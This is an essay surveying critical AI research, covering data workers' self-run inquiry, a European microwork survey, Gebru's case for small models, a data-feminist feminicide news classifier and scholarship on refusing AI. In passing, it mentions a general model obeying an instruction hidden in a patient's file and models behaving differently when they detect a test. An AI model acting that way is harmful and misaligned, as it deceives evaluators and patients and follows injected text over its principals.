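Data workers label images, check the output of AI models and screen violent posts. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and DAIR's research lead, recalls interviewing them in the slums of Buenos Aires and among Syrian refugees in Bulgaria. The research won her awards, but the workers' conditions stayed the same. In 2023 she began a project in which data workers would do the research themselves.

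*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* describes how Miceli, Dinika and colleagues recruited 25 data workers from ten countries between 2023 and 2025. All had some experience of organising colleagues. Each signed up for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total. The hourly rate was that of an entry-level researcher in Germany. After training in research methods, the workers chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues and managed a budget to pay interviewees and illustrators. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication.

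The workers produced 21 pieces, including podcasts, comics, films and reports. They own the work and publish it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. This spares them from repeating painful stories to every journalist, but it also lets the companies they criticise reuse the work.

In Germany, three people who moderated posts for Meta at the outsourcing firm Telus Digital adapted 100 questions that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. They recorded a podcast that named both companies, although they had signed strict confidentiality agreements. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and spoke German because their accents in English might have given them away. They then turned their complaints into a letter, which Miceli read to members of the European Parliament.

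In Nairobi, Botlhokwa Ranta interviewed migrant women who, like her, had moderated content for Meta at the outsourcing firm Sama. They described sexual violence and said that depending on work visas made it hard to leave. Ranta also learned that a group of dismissed workers could not afford to go home, and a fundraiser paid for passports and tickets for 11 women. The interviews were traumatic for her. The organisers brought in a therapist, and Miceli wishes they had done so earlier.

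Other pieces in the Data Workers' Inquiry collection describe Mechanical Turk workers who receive gift cards instead of money and Syrian annotators with too little training. Miceli argues that bad working conditions also lower the quality of training data, which would give even developers with no interest in labour rights a reason to care about those conditions.

The inquiry is good evidence that particular abuses happened at particular firms. It can't show how common they are, because Miceli and her colleagues chose people who were already organising, and contented workers are less likely to join a union. Some of its apparent successes also began before the project. Miceli counts support for a workers' council at Telus among the project's activities, but she and her colleagues note that the moderators already had a council when they joined. The tickets home are more clearly a result of the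 project.

Paying workers as researchers did not make them the organisers' equals. The organisers still had to decide how much to edit workers' drafts, and one worker annoyed them by defending free-market economics in a project based on Marx. Salim Wagner, in *Rethinking the inquiry*, concedes that no method can remove the power imbalance between academics and the workers they recruit. Miceli herself wrote that the project did not fix data work or change the AI industry.

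### A survey of Europe's microtask workers

Miceli used a more conventional design to collect quantitative data. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) draws on 577 online questionnaires from nine European countries, as well as interviews and focus groups. It covers microwork, meaning short, badly paid tasks such as recording a sentence or labelling a photograph.

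Respondents had a median age of 27, and 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. Three-quarters earned less than €50 a month from the platforms, with a median of €20 to €25, and fewer than a fifth relied on microwork as their main income. Twenty-one per cent were born outside the country where they lived. In the focus groups, participants talked about migrants whose qualifications had not got them a decent job. Workers also complained that platforms withheld pay arbitrarily.

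Content moderators suffered the worst injuries. Miceli and colleagues report fainting, burnout, psychotic episodes and at least one suicide. These accounts do not come from the questionnaire, so they cannot be used with its percentages to estimate how many microworkers suffer such harm. They suggest that moderators and microworkers need different protection. A student who labels photographs for €20 a month needs a way to challenge a rejected task, while a full-time moderator needs mental-health care and the freedom to talk about the job.

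The sample has limits. Two-thirds of the respondents lived in Portugal, Italy or Spain, and the researchers recruited through online platforms, which would miss many employees of outsourcing firms. The Left group in the European Parliament paid for the project while the EU was settling its Platform Work Directive, and the report urged lawmakers to treat microworkers as platform workers. The funder's position in the debate doesn't make the figures wrong, and those on education have independent support. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a separate survey of more than 5,000 European data workers, many of whom were also highly educated.

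DAIR published the report with two partners under a licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions. The six researchers are listed as its authors, and the respondents supplied answers, as in any survey, so the project follows DAIR's principles less closely than the inquiry does. The survey also provides information on age and income that 25 hand-picked organisers could not.

### The case for small systems

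DAIR also has a view about what engineers should build, and Gebru (2026) criticizes training "one giant model for everything" in *Frugal AI*, an interview that the AI Now Institute published with two partners. Her main example is Whisper, OpenAI's program for transcribing and translating speech. Older speech recognition misheard words, but Whisper sometimes makes up whole sentences. In one case, as she tells it, Whisper turned a remark about a necklace into a statement about a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. Doctors use Whisper for notes on patients, and no one can find its mistakes if the recording is not kept.

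Gebru blames the lack of a defined task, which she and Torres had already given as the reason nobody can make a general system safe. Whisper is an awkward example, though, because it is much narrower than a chatbot. The words it makes up probably have more to do with how it generates text, one likely piece after another, than with how many tasks it does. A program that only transcribed speech could have the same fault if engineers built it the same way.

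Her economic argument is stronger. When Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, investors told small language companies to close. According to Gebru, people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned them that they would soon be out of business and should sell their data instead. Customers told them to come back when they covered more languages, so a firm that knows Amharic well has to pretend it also knows Zulu.

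Gebru proposes that Lesan, Ghana NLP and similar organisations form a federation. They would share data with one another and offer customers a single connection to all their languages, while each kept control of its own work. She cites the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media as a model. DAIR is also building a computing cluster for itself and its peers. It estimates that a single payment of $400,000 will replace cloud services costing almost $2 million a year. On those figures, the hardware would pay for itself in under three months of full use, excluding electricity and staff costs.

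Since 2025, general models have made part of this case harder to defend. They can write and repair large programs, solve research-level mathematics problems and work for hours on tasks their developers did not specify in training. A federation of small tools can do only the jobs that somebody has foreseen. Gebru's remark that what is happening in the United States "is not innovation" does not fit this record. Her claim that Lesan outperforms the big companies' models dates from 2023, and checking it now would require repeating the comparison with current models, on texts chosen by Amharic and Tigrinya speakers.

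The safety argument has held up better, but it has a gap. A hospital that buys a general model can define a task for it and test it on the hospital's own X-rays, just as it would test a specialised program. Gebru's best answer would be that the model keeps all its other abilities, which the X-ray test doesn't cover. It might obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a patient's file. More capable models have more of these untested abilities, which makes the problem worse. However, a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee safety, since face recognition has a well-defined task and Gebru herself lists it among the bad uses of computer vision.

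Her argument about ownership applies even if a general model translates Tigrinya perfectly, because the model's owner can still raise the price or drop the language. DAIR holds that the people who speak a language should profit most from technology for it. Tigrinya speakers may have to choose between a weaker tool they control and a better one they rent. For a patient who needs to understand a doctor today, the better one may be the right choice.

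### Independence and access

The AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League share many of DAIR's concerns but work differently. AI Now writes mainly for legislators and regulators and brings other organisations together around events such as the 2026 AI summit in India. The Algorithmic Justice League mainly runs public campaigns, while DAIR puts more effort into fieldwork, datasets and tools. A policy institute can respond to a draft law within weeks, but research that depends on earning people's trust can take years, so DAIR benefits from the arguments AI Now publishes.

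DAIR still can't see inside the most capable models. Outsiders can question a commercial chatbot but can't inspect its training data, and the company can change the model or withdraw access. A $400,000 cluster also couldn't train a comparable system for study. DAIR instead asks the people who do the work. Two contributors to the Data Workers' Inquiry describe posing as chatbots in France for the data company Scale AI, which no test of the software would have revealed.

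Data workers usually can't tell whether a model could plan a cyberattack or behave differently when it detects a test. Gebru deliberately set such questions aside in 2023, when she called for a focus on "real harms" instead of "imagined 'existential risks'". To investigate them, an institute would need specialists and, for closed models, cooperation from the companies, which might set conditions on what it could publish. DAIR would find those conditions hard to accept. Gebru would instead put the burden of proof on the companies and invest in other kinds of technology in the meantime. DAIR would not need access to a laboratory for that, but a regulator would still need people who could judge the evidence.

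## Data feminism and a classifier for news of feminicide

DAIR's principles mostly concern how researchers treat the people they work with. Before DAIR existed, Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT and Lauren Klein of Emory University had published seven principles of their own in their book *Data Feminism* (2020). These come from intersectional feminism and also cover the data itself, from the decision to collect it to what people do with the results. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) applies the seven principles to AI and suggests two more. Neither author is mainly a critic of existential-risk work, which their 21-page paper discusses in a few sentences.

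### Nine principles

Researchers should first ask who benefits from a system and who is harmed by it, a principle called *examine power*. American landlords use screening programs that rate tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. Tenants have no similar tool for finding out whether a landlord has evicted people unfairly. *Challenge power* means acting on the answers. The Worker Info Exchange does so by pooling data from ride-hailing drivers, who can then question the companies they drive for. The suggested principle on *environmental impact* adds water use, energy use and climate damage to the harms considered. Klein and D'Ignazio cite Google's use of 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, though that figure covers the whole company, not only its AI.

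Other principles concern whose knowledge counts. *Rethink binaries and hierarchies* means distrusting categories that look natural, as when a program that supposedly detects a person's gender sorts everyone into two categories. *Elevate emotion and embodiment* means treating what people learn from living in a particular body as evidence. Joy Buolamwini used her own face to show how badly face recognition worked on Black women. *Embrace pluralism* means drawing on several kinds of expertise and giving priority to the people a system affects most. Maria Antoniak and her colleagues asked pregnant people and healthcare providers about their hopes and fears for a pregnancy chatbot before anyone built one.

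The remaining principles deal with how researchers handle data. *Consider context* means finding out who produced a dataset and why, because the filters that prepare text for language models can favour writing by people of higher social status. *Make labour visible* means crediting everyone whose work a system relies on, such as the Kenyan workers who screened offensive text for ChatGPT.

The suggested principle on *consent* is still a sketch. Klein and D'Ignazio have in mind sexual deepfakes (fake pornographic images of real people) and the use of family photographs and artwork as training data. They mention that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, defines sexual consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Reversibility would be hard to apply to AI, because deleting a photograph from a dataset does not remove its influence on a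 model already trained on it.

### The paradox of exposure

Collecting more data about neglected people can hurt them. D'Ignazio and Klein call this the paradox of exposure, because those who would gain most from being counted may also face "the most danger from that same counting". A clinic might list the undocumented migrants living nearby to learn how many there are, but the immigration police could use the list to find them.

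Staying out of the records is also dangerous. Data & Society points out that AI systems that assess domestic violence risk learn from institutional definitions, so they miss abuse that leaves no visible injury or documented report. The software may therefore rate a woman who is afraid to call the police as low-risk.

Klein and D'Ignazio tell researchers to work through the possible harms with the community before a project starts, and to ask whether it needs technology at all. This is sensible advice, but they don't say how much danger is too much, or who decides when a community disagrees. The problem arises even over whether to name the victims. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reimagining Data Work* that some newsrooms name murdered women to honour them, while Korean newsrooms usually withhold names to protect families' privacy. Naming the dead is taboo among the Apache and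 among Aboriginal groups in Australia.

### Records of gender-related killings

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Many Latin American activists prefer the word to "femicide" because it draws attention to states that let such killings go unpunished. An estimated 81,100 women and girls were intentionally killed in 2021, according to *Strategies to overcome barriers to the statistical representation of femicide data*. In 45% of cases, the records lacked enough context to tell whether gender had played a part.

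Activists in many countries have responded by keeping their own records, which they call counterdata. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes one such database, Los Feminicidios en México, which an activist and geophysicist built from daily press reports of killings since 2016. Users can filter its map by the victim's age, the location and whether anyone has verified the report. The database exposed undercounting in official figures.

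The work is slow and distressing. Activists search the news, read one account of a murder after another and copy the details into a spreadsheet by hand. D'Ignazio and colleagues in Latin America, Britain and the United States set up the Data Against Feminicide project to help them. *Data activism against feminicide* (Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio, 2023) reports that the project mapped more than 180 initiatives that record gender-related violence and interviewed 41 activists and groups in 18 countries.

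In slides for a meeting on gender statistics, D'Ignazio (2021) turned three of the principles into instructions for designing the tools. Designers were to work with people already counting feminicides (pluralism), let each group define feminicide in its own way (context), and ease activists' physical and emotional work without disrupting their routines (making labour visible).

### How the alert system works

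The project built two tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, dates and ages in an article. The other sends activists email alerts about killings in the news. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes how the alerts work.

Each group chooses search words, a region and a set of news sources. Every day the system runs the search on three news services, one of which follows more than 60,000 sources, and downloads the matching articles. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each article a score for how likely it is to describe a feminicide. The system normally keeps articles that score above 0.75. It picks out people, dates and ages, groups articles that seem to concern the same death, and emails the list to the activists, who read the articles and decide what to record.

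The grouping matters because activists found it exhausting to read many accounts of the same murder. For Women Count USA, which records killings of women across the United States, the search matched about 15,000 articles a day and the classifier kept 0.94% of them, or roughly 140. For the Argentine group Mumalá, it kept 9% of about 800, or roughly 70.

The classifier was simple even for its time. Dogan (2022) says in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* that the pilot used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here estimates a probability from an article's text. The default English and Spanish models were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles.

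The pilot model correctly classified 81% of 74 held-out test articles and found 93% of the relevant ones. Of its roughly 14 mistakes, at most five were relevant articles it missed, and the rest were false alarms. That is a reasonable balance for this purpose, because an activist can delete an irrelevant article but can't record a death she never hears about. But the test set was so small that each article changed the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

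Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Groups that tracked all feminicides in a region found cases they would otherwise have missed, and Women Count USA reported 38 in a single week. Groups that tracked Black or Indigenous victims in the United States did much worse. Every week Dogan's team asked how far participants agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, on a scale from 1 to 5:

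| What the group tracked | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All other groups | 3.86 |

Some of these groups received no relevant articles in some weeks, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time. The first training set may have contained too few articles about Black and Indigenous women. Journalists also report these deaths less often, which leaves fewer articles for a classifier to find, and they leave out the victim's race and misgender trans women. Bhargava and colleagues add that many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish on Facebook, as PDF files or only offline, where the system could not collect their stories.

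The team then built specialized datasets and models with the groups concerned. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) presents this work as a way of designing for intersecting identities from the start. To find police killings of women, one model looks for police violence and another separates feminicides from the other cases. In early evaluations, the specialized models returned a much higher share of relevant articles. But they could not fill the gaps in press coverage, and Dogan concluded that participatory methods "cannot fully mitigate these failures".

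By 2022, 26 groups were running almost 100 searches, and the system processed about 100,000 articles a day. Klein and D'Ignazio call the uptake impressive. The number of groups was equal to about one in seven of the 180 initiatives that the project later mapped, which is respectable for a tool that was then available only by invitation. Anyone can now download the tools for free in English, Spanish and Portuguese. According to Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation that gave the project an honorary mention, five Brazilian groups have tested and helped to improve the models, and the team has begun work on a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya.

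### Why the activists kept the final decision

The activists objected to automating the whole process. They told D'Ignazio that no general definition of feminicide would work everywhere. A legal definition may leave out trans women or killings in public places, and a group that records deaths its government ignores can't adopt that government's categories. They also saw reading about each murdered woman and writing down her name as a way to honour the dead, which would be lost if a program saved them time by filling in the database by itself.

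Public-health researchers have reason to want a shared definition. "Strategies to overcome barriers" recommends that agencies agree on one and write it into law, and *Understudied and underaddressed* notes that conflicting definitions make femicide in Europe harder to measure. Researchers who want to know whether a law reduced killings in two countries need figures that use the same definition in both. Activists could meet much of this need by recording the same basic facts, such as the killer's relationship to the victim and any earlier violence, and letting each user apply a definition. There would still be disputes over which facts to record.

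### The annotation workshops

Members of the same team later considered a different tool that would recognise harmful reporting, such as articles that blame a victim for her own murder. Such a tool needs articles that people have labelled with good and bad practices. Outsourced data workers usually do this labelling, with no say in what the labels are. Between December 2024 and October 2025, Gao and colleagues instead involved 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries.

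Fifty people attended the first online workshop, held in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tried out a draft list of labels. They disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a killing. Translation also caused problems. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and Spanish speakers took it to mean *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women.

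The organisers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. Most Spanish speakers came from Latin America and could agree on changes. Participants in one group explained that mentioning a machete carries a stigma in the Caribbean that mentioning a gun does not, and they refined the label for reports that make people seem alien. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They had to deal with "honour killings" and "dowry deaths", and found it much harder to agree. A participant from Egypt warned that English-language reporting in her region is usually more progressive than reporting in Arabic, so a collection of English articles would mislead anyone studying the region's press.

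Gao and colleagues say the Spanish speakers reached a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement negotiated for a particular task and setting. They admit that the participants' shared feminist commitments made this easier. A workshop that also included police officers or tabloid editors would have been a harder test of the method.

Pay was another difficulty. The first workshop was unpaid. Participants in the later ones received $60, or $100 if they led a group, and 28 people went on to annotate articles at home for a base payment of $40 and up to $150 more. The organisers wanted to avoid piece rates, so someone who labelled one article earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 could earn at most $190, or just over $3 an article. The organisers did not let participants set the amounts because university budgets left little room for choice. Some payments also arrived late.

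After ten months the organisers had a dataset and a group of people who wanted to continue, but no AI tool. Participants feared that a tool would make stories more alike or invent facts, and one suggested that the discussions might make it unnecessary. The organisers had left open from the start whether to build anything, though this is a poor result by the usual standards of software development.

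### The pause letter and "future hypothetical harm"

Klein and D'Ignazio mention the 2023 pause letter once, citing the "skewed gender balance" of its signatories as a sign that AI excludes women. They also point to the choice of witnesses for congressional hearings and the appointment to OpenAI's board of Larry Summers, who had made derogatory remarks about women in science. They give no count of the signatories and don't discuss the pause or the letter's other demands.

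Klein and D'Ignazio return to the subject under the principle on emotion and embodiment. They write that people in powerful positions "sound the alarm on future hypothetical harm", such as robots developing nuclear weapons, while researchers who are women, queer or people of colour have pointed to harm that AI does now. Klein and D'Ignazio give evidence only of this present harm. Besides Buolamwini's work on face recognition, they cite LAION, a public collection of images and captions for training AI. Teams led by Black women first documented its racist and misogynistic material, including images of rape. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, LAION's makers took notice and withdrew the data only after white researchers at Stanford repeated the work.

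If that account is right, the makers of LAION ignored an accurate warning because of who gave it. This is a good reason to ask whose views on AI are heard, but like the argument from eugenicist origins, it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. It also counts against judging any warning by its signatories, as the remark about the pause letter comes close to doing. Klein and D'Ignazio could reply, as Silva and Oduro might, that a narrow group will overlook dangers it does not face itself. That would justify including more people and dangers in the discussion, without removing any already there.

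One of their demands, that developers test models before release, applies to highly capable systems regardless of their view of the letter. They quote with approval a White House order that called for standardised evaluations. Such tests could cover help with weapons as well as racial bias.

### Can the principles settle a design choice?

The alert system offers a small test of whether the principles influenced the team's decisions. When the first model failed groups that tracked Black and Indigenous victims, the team built new models. Dogan justified this by the principle of rethinking binaries and hierarchies, whereas Bhargava and colleagues cited considering context and embracing pluralism. The decision was sound, but if such different principles support it equally well, the low ratings probably prompted it, rather than the principles.

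Principles can also conflict. The first annotation workshop included as many perspectives as possible but lost the local context that gave the labels meaning. The organisers solved this by splitting the groups, but the principles did not specify how to divide them. Defenders can answer that no list of principles, in medicine or law for example, removes the need for judgment, and that data feminists at least ask the people affected to help make those judgments. But somebody still has to choose those people and decide what happens when they disagree.

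Klein and D'Ignazio cite Mona Sloane and her colleagues, who warn that participation "is not a design fix for machine learning". Researchers may consult people too late to change anything, or use their unpaid time to make a finished product look legitimate. More involvement isn't always better for participants, especially when the work means reading about murders. Many who attended the later workshops chose not to annotate at home.

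A few activists can label 400 articles and argue over each one, but they can't do that with the text used to train a general language model. Klein and D'Ignazio concede that large pre-trained models need so much data and computing power that involving small groups in creating them is far more difficult. They welcome open models and public disclosure, and suggest publicly funded systems that citizens help to design.

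A group could instead write its definition of feminicide in plain language and ask one of today's general models to apply it. This might spare the group the labelling and would let it change the definition in an afternoon. The group would still have to check the answers against its own records, especially for victims the first classifier missed. Gebru's objection about ownership would also apply, since a company would control the model. Dependence on another service already disrupted the project when an outage at its main news service stopped deliveries for more than three months in 2021 and 2022, and use of the alerts fell. A small classifier on a university server avoids some of this risk, but in *Catherine D'Ignazio, Counting Feminicide*, a review of D'Ignazio's book on the project, Yuce (2026) asks how such systems can survive once the academic grants end.

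It is also unclear how to measure success. Activists want the killings to stop, but none of these evaluations tests whether better records help stop them. Yuce notes that D'Ignazio herself claims only a modest role for data, next to legal work, organising and care. A narrower test would take killings that a group learned about from other sources, such as relatives or social media, and check how many the alerts had also found. It should report the results separately for Black, Indigenous and trans victims.

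Vethman et al. (2025) report the objection that comparing subgroups like this is a narrow, mostly technical reading of intersectionality. The objection is fair, because a better classifier score for Indigenous victims would not change the police or the press. But an average over all the groups in the pilot would have hidden the failure that led the team to build new models.

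## Refusing to collect data or to build and use AI

The workshops on feminicide news ended without an AI tool, which some feminist and Indigenous scholars would consider a legitimate result. They write about refusal, a reasoned decision not to supply data or not to build or use a system, often paired with an alternative.

An illustrator who avoids an image generator because the company trained it on other people's drawings, and says so, is refusing. Someone who has never tried one because she has no use for it is only abstaining. Refusal here means people deciding what they won't do for a company, which is unrelated to a chatbot declining a request because its company has restricted what it will do.

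### From anthropology to medicine

The anthropologist Audra Simpson developed the idea while studying her own Mohawk community, Kahnawake, near Montreal. Older studies of the Iroquois, to whom the Mohawk belong, focused on ceremony and unchanging tradition, but the people Simpson knew were arguing about who counted as a member. Canadian law had long taken Indian status away from women who married white men and given it to white women who married Indian men. Canada restored the women's status in the 1980s but let each reserve write its own membership rules, and Kahnawake's 1984 code required 50% Indian ancestry.

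In *On Ethnographic Refusal*, Simpson (2007) sets out these rules and their history but leaves out her neighbours' private troubles with them. One man kept telling her that "no one seems to know" about cases like his. He knew that she knew his situation, so she took the remark as a request to drop the subject. She describes her method as a calculation of "what you need to know and what I refuse to write in".

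This kind of silence could protect powerful people inside a community, and in Kahnawake it could most obviously have harmed the women who had lost their status. Simpson mostly avoids the problem because she does report that band councils (the elected reserve governments) fought the women's claims. In a later essay, *Consent's Revenge*, she says she will not tell the internal story of her people's struggle but will tell "the story of their constraint". Silence would be harder to defend if a researcher also hid the rules.

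In *R-Words*, Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang (2014) apply the idea to social research in general. They argue that universities invite marginalised people to speak mainly about their pain, that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a problem needs. Much social science assumes that if an injury is documented, an outside authority will repair it. Tuck has found that the repair rarely comes, and that people are left with a story in which they are broken. She and Yang see little point in a study designed to convince people who are completely closed to its message. A campaign might do better with billboards, videos or a speaking tour.

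This argument also counts against much of the research on AI's present harms, which collects painful stories in the hope of persuading legislators. The Data Workers' Inquiry let workers choose the questions and own the results, which answers part of the objection. But if members of parliament already know that content moderators suffer and still do nothing, another harrowing interview may achieve too little to justify what it puts the speaker through.

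Tuck and Yang's example of an alternative is a series of photographs by the artist Ken Gonzales-Day. He erased the victim and the rope from old pictures of lynchings in California and the Southwest, so the viewer sees only the crowd. A researcher could similarly study an outsourcing firm's contracts and managers instead of asking content moderators to describe the worst video they ever saw.

The same example helps explain how critics can demand that companies publish their training data while defending a community's right to keep its own data private. Tuck and Yang want an ethics that distinguishes power, which they say deserves harsh scrutiny, from people. The distinction is less clear for a tribal government, which may be weak relative to a state or a company but powerful relative to its own members.

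None of this early work was about AI. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin brought the work on refusal closer to AI by writing about genetics and medicine. Under informed consent, a doctor explains a study and the patient agrees to take part. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) objects that this practice links receiving information with giving permission. She wants institutions to expect that well-informed people may say no, and to ask for their views long before recruitment starts.

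One of her cases concerns the San of southern Africa. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of four Khoisan people in *Nature*. Each participant had consented and ethics boards had approved the study, but nobody had asked the San councils. At a 2013 workshop in Kimberley, South Africa, council members negotiated with scientists from a different project, the South African genome programme. They asked for training so that San people could do genomics themselves, and for a rule requiring later users of the data to seek consent again. The scientists doubted that they could enforce such a rule once the data were public. Conditions on open AI datasets are hard to enforce for the same reason.

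The San also refused a researcher's small request for a translation of an elder's prayer. A younger council member answered that nobody had translated most of the English discussion either. Benjamin thought the exchange became more equal after that.

### The Feminist Data Manifest-No

After a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019, ten scholars brought these ideas into data studies with the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, 2019). Each of its ten statements pairs a refusal with a commitment. In a longer note on why they chose refusal, the scholars credit Simpson, Tuck and other Indigenous feminist thinkers, who hold that saying no to a colonial authority also asserts another authority.

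The third statement rejects keeping data about people forever and commits the signatories to laying data "to rest" when they no longer serve the people they describe. The seventh rejects the claim that data systems are too technical for those who live with them to understand, and commits the signatories to making the systems intelligible and controllable. The fifth rejects "phony 'ethics'" that let the makers of a system escape responsibility, and commits the signatories to a feminist data ethics that demands justice.

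Pairing refusals with commitments answers the complaint that refusers only say no, though most of the commitments are vaguer than the refusals. The commitment to lay data to rest is the most practical, since a hospital could write a deletion date into a contract. The eighth statement refuses "work about minoritized people" and commits to work with and for them. Taken literally, this would rule out some useful audits. An auditor who tests a face-recognition program on public photographs of Black politicians has usually not consulted them, but her audit may still help many Black people.

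None of the ten statements deals with extinction or highly capable future systems. They could apply to such systems, because a company would need data, workers and customers for those too, but they were written with the data practices of 2019 in mind.

### Who refuses, and what came of it

Research subjects can take their data back. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to Arizona State University, hoping to learn why diabetes had become so deadly among them. Scientists then used the samples for research that the consent forms had not specified. The tribe sued, and in a 2010 settlement the university paid $700,000 and returned the blood. Benjamin describes how the delegation that collected it wore white lab coats, sang, prayed and cried. She warns against calling this hostility to science, since the donors had wanted research that they did not receive. Writers and artists would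 find it harder to take back their work, because a company cannot easily remove one person's work from a trained model.

Workers can refuse to build AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir later took over much of the work. Google's promise was voluntary, and the company removed it from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

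Engineers can also start by refusing the way an employer frames a problem. Barabas (*Refusal in Data Ethics*, 2022) argues that engineers often lack the concepts to question the power relations behind their work. She describes refusal as setting boundaries that open up other questions. An engineer asked to predict which defendants will miss a court date might ask why the court schedules hearings during working hours.

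Institutions can decline to buy AI systems. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) dropped a plan to add face recognition to its campus cameras in February 2020 after students protested. The campaign group Fight for the Future had run about 400 photographs of UCLA athletes and staff through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 58 of them with police mugshots. The decision protected people on that campus, but suppliers could still sell the technology elsewhere.

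Finally, the public can ban a use through its representatives. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Boston followed in 2020, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops and other private businesses open to the public. Some bans were later relaxed. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia banned almost all use by local police in 2021, then allowed it with conditions a year later.

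Where bans remained, some officers found ways around them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras for about two years, despite the limits in the 2022 ordinance. Bans may still limit use of the technology, since a few searches through another police force are much less than routine use. But a ban needs rules on private cameras and on searches run by other forces, and someone to check the records.

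### Queer artists and generative AI

The most detailed recent evidence on refusing generative AI comes from *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews of about an hour each with 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. The artists worked in media from fan fiction and video games to crochet and ceramics, and only one made a living mainly from art. Eight had never used generative AI, six used it rarely and one sometimes. Nine disliked or strongly disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

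Many of them made art for friends or an online community, often as a gift. They objected that companies had trained models without artists' consent and that employers would use the models to cut jobs or shorten deadlines. One fan artist compared the training to tracing, which her community already treats as an offence when the original artist hasn't agreed. Some also doubted that consent would be enough, because a willing contributor still couldn't control what others made with the model.

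Their refusals took several forms. One illustrator chose never to use AI image generators. Another artist stopped putting work online and now shows it only in person, which keeps it away from scrapers and from most of its potential audience. Fan-fiction writers put "do not scrape" notices above their stories, though the participant who described this doubted the notices would stop anyone. Refusal was partial for a science-fiction writer, who would not let AI write her stories but used it for background research and for editing pitch letters.

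Artists also policed one another by looking for extra fingers in pictures and publicly accusing people of using AI. Sometimes they were wrong, and the practice hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Friends of one participant changed their drawing styles or filmed themselves at work to prove that they had drawn their own pictures. The finger test has also become less reliable since 2024, as image generators have improved. Several participants wanted AI images labelled, but Taylor and colleagues warn that compulsory proof of authorship would itself be a form of surveillance.

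We can't tell from this sample how common these views are. The recruitment notice invited both positive and negative attitudes, but mostly sceptics answered, and the researchers then chose to study the scepticism. The participants were also young, with a median age of 26 among those who gave their age. The interviews are good evidence of why some artists refuse and what they lose by refusing, but they contain no evidence that any developer changed its training data as a result.

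Taylor and colleagues suggest tools that would make refusal more effective, such as a web standard that lets a site allow search engines but block AI scrapers. They expect some companies to ignore it, since such standards usually rely on custom rather than law. They also suggest a model that makes only one picture a week, which would be of little use to a manager trying to replace illustrators.

Others apply refusal to activism and teaching. Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025), in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, offer a model of how activists, including those in housing campaigns, can resist the pressure to express every claim as data. *Teaching to say 'no'* brings the debate into social-science classrooms. It builds on the work of writers who want researchers to refuse harmful studies rather than reflect on the harm and carry on.

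### Refusal compared with a pause

The 2023 pause letter also asked people to stop building something, but it worked differently from most refusals.

| Action | Who decides | What would end it | Does it bind a developer who disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding data | The person or community the data describe | Terms that they accept | Only if a law or contract protects the data |
| Declining to build | Employees | A change in the project or the workforce | No, another firm can take the work |
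| Declining to buy | The institution's managers, often under pressure | A new decision by the managers | No, the developer loses one customer |
| Banning a use | A legislature or city council | Repeal | It binds users in that place and may leave the developer alone |
| Pausing training above GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if the laboratories fail to act | The end of six months or of a government moratorium | Only if a government imposes it |

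The pause could end on a set date, even if no one outside the laboratories was satisfied. Refusal usually lasts until a condition is met. For example, the Havasupai could give blood again to scientists they trusted, and an illustrator could license her drawings for a fair price. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence also set conditions, so it is closer to refusal than the pause was.

City bans and purchasing decisions come after a model exists, which is too late if training itself is dangerous. But a pause on training would not have returned the Havasupai tribe's blood samples or kept face recognition off a campus.

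Refusal can also be a response to catastrophic risk. Benjamin mentions residents of Roxbury, in Boston, who organised against a laboratory for the world's most dangerous microbes. Boston University finished the building in 2008, but lawsuits and safety reviews kept its highest-security section from starting work until 2018. The residents didn't stop the laboratory, but they won this delay and a much closer examination of the risks. They could do this because the laboratory needed permits and had a fixed location. People living near a data centre might use similar powers over land or water, though stopping one building would not stop a company that can train its model elsewhere.

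### The costs of saying no

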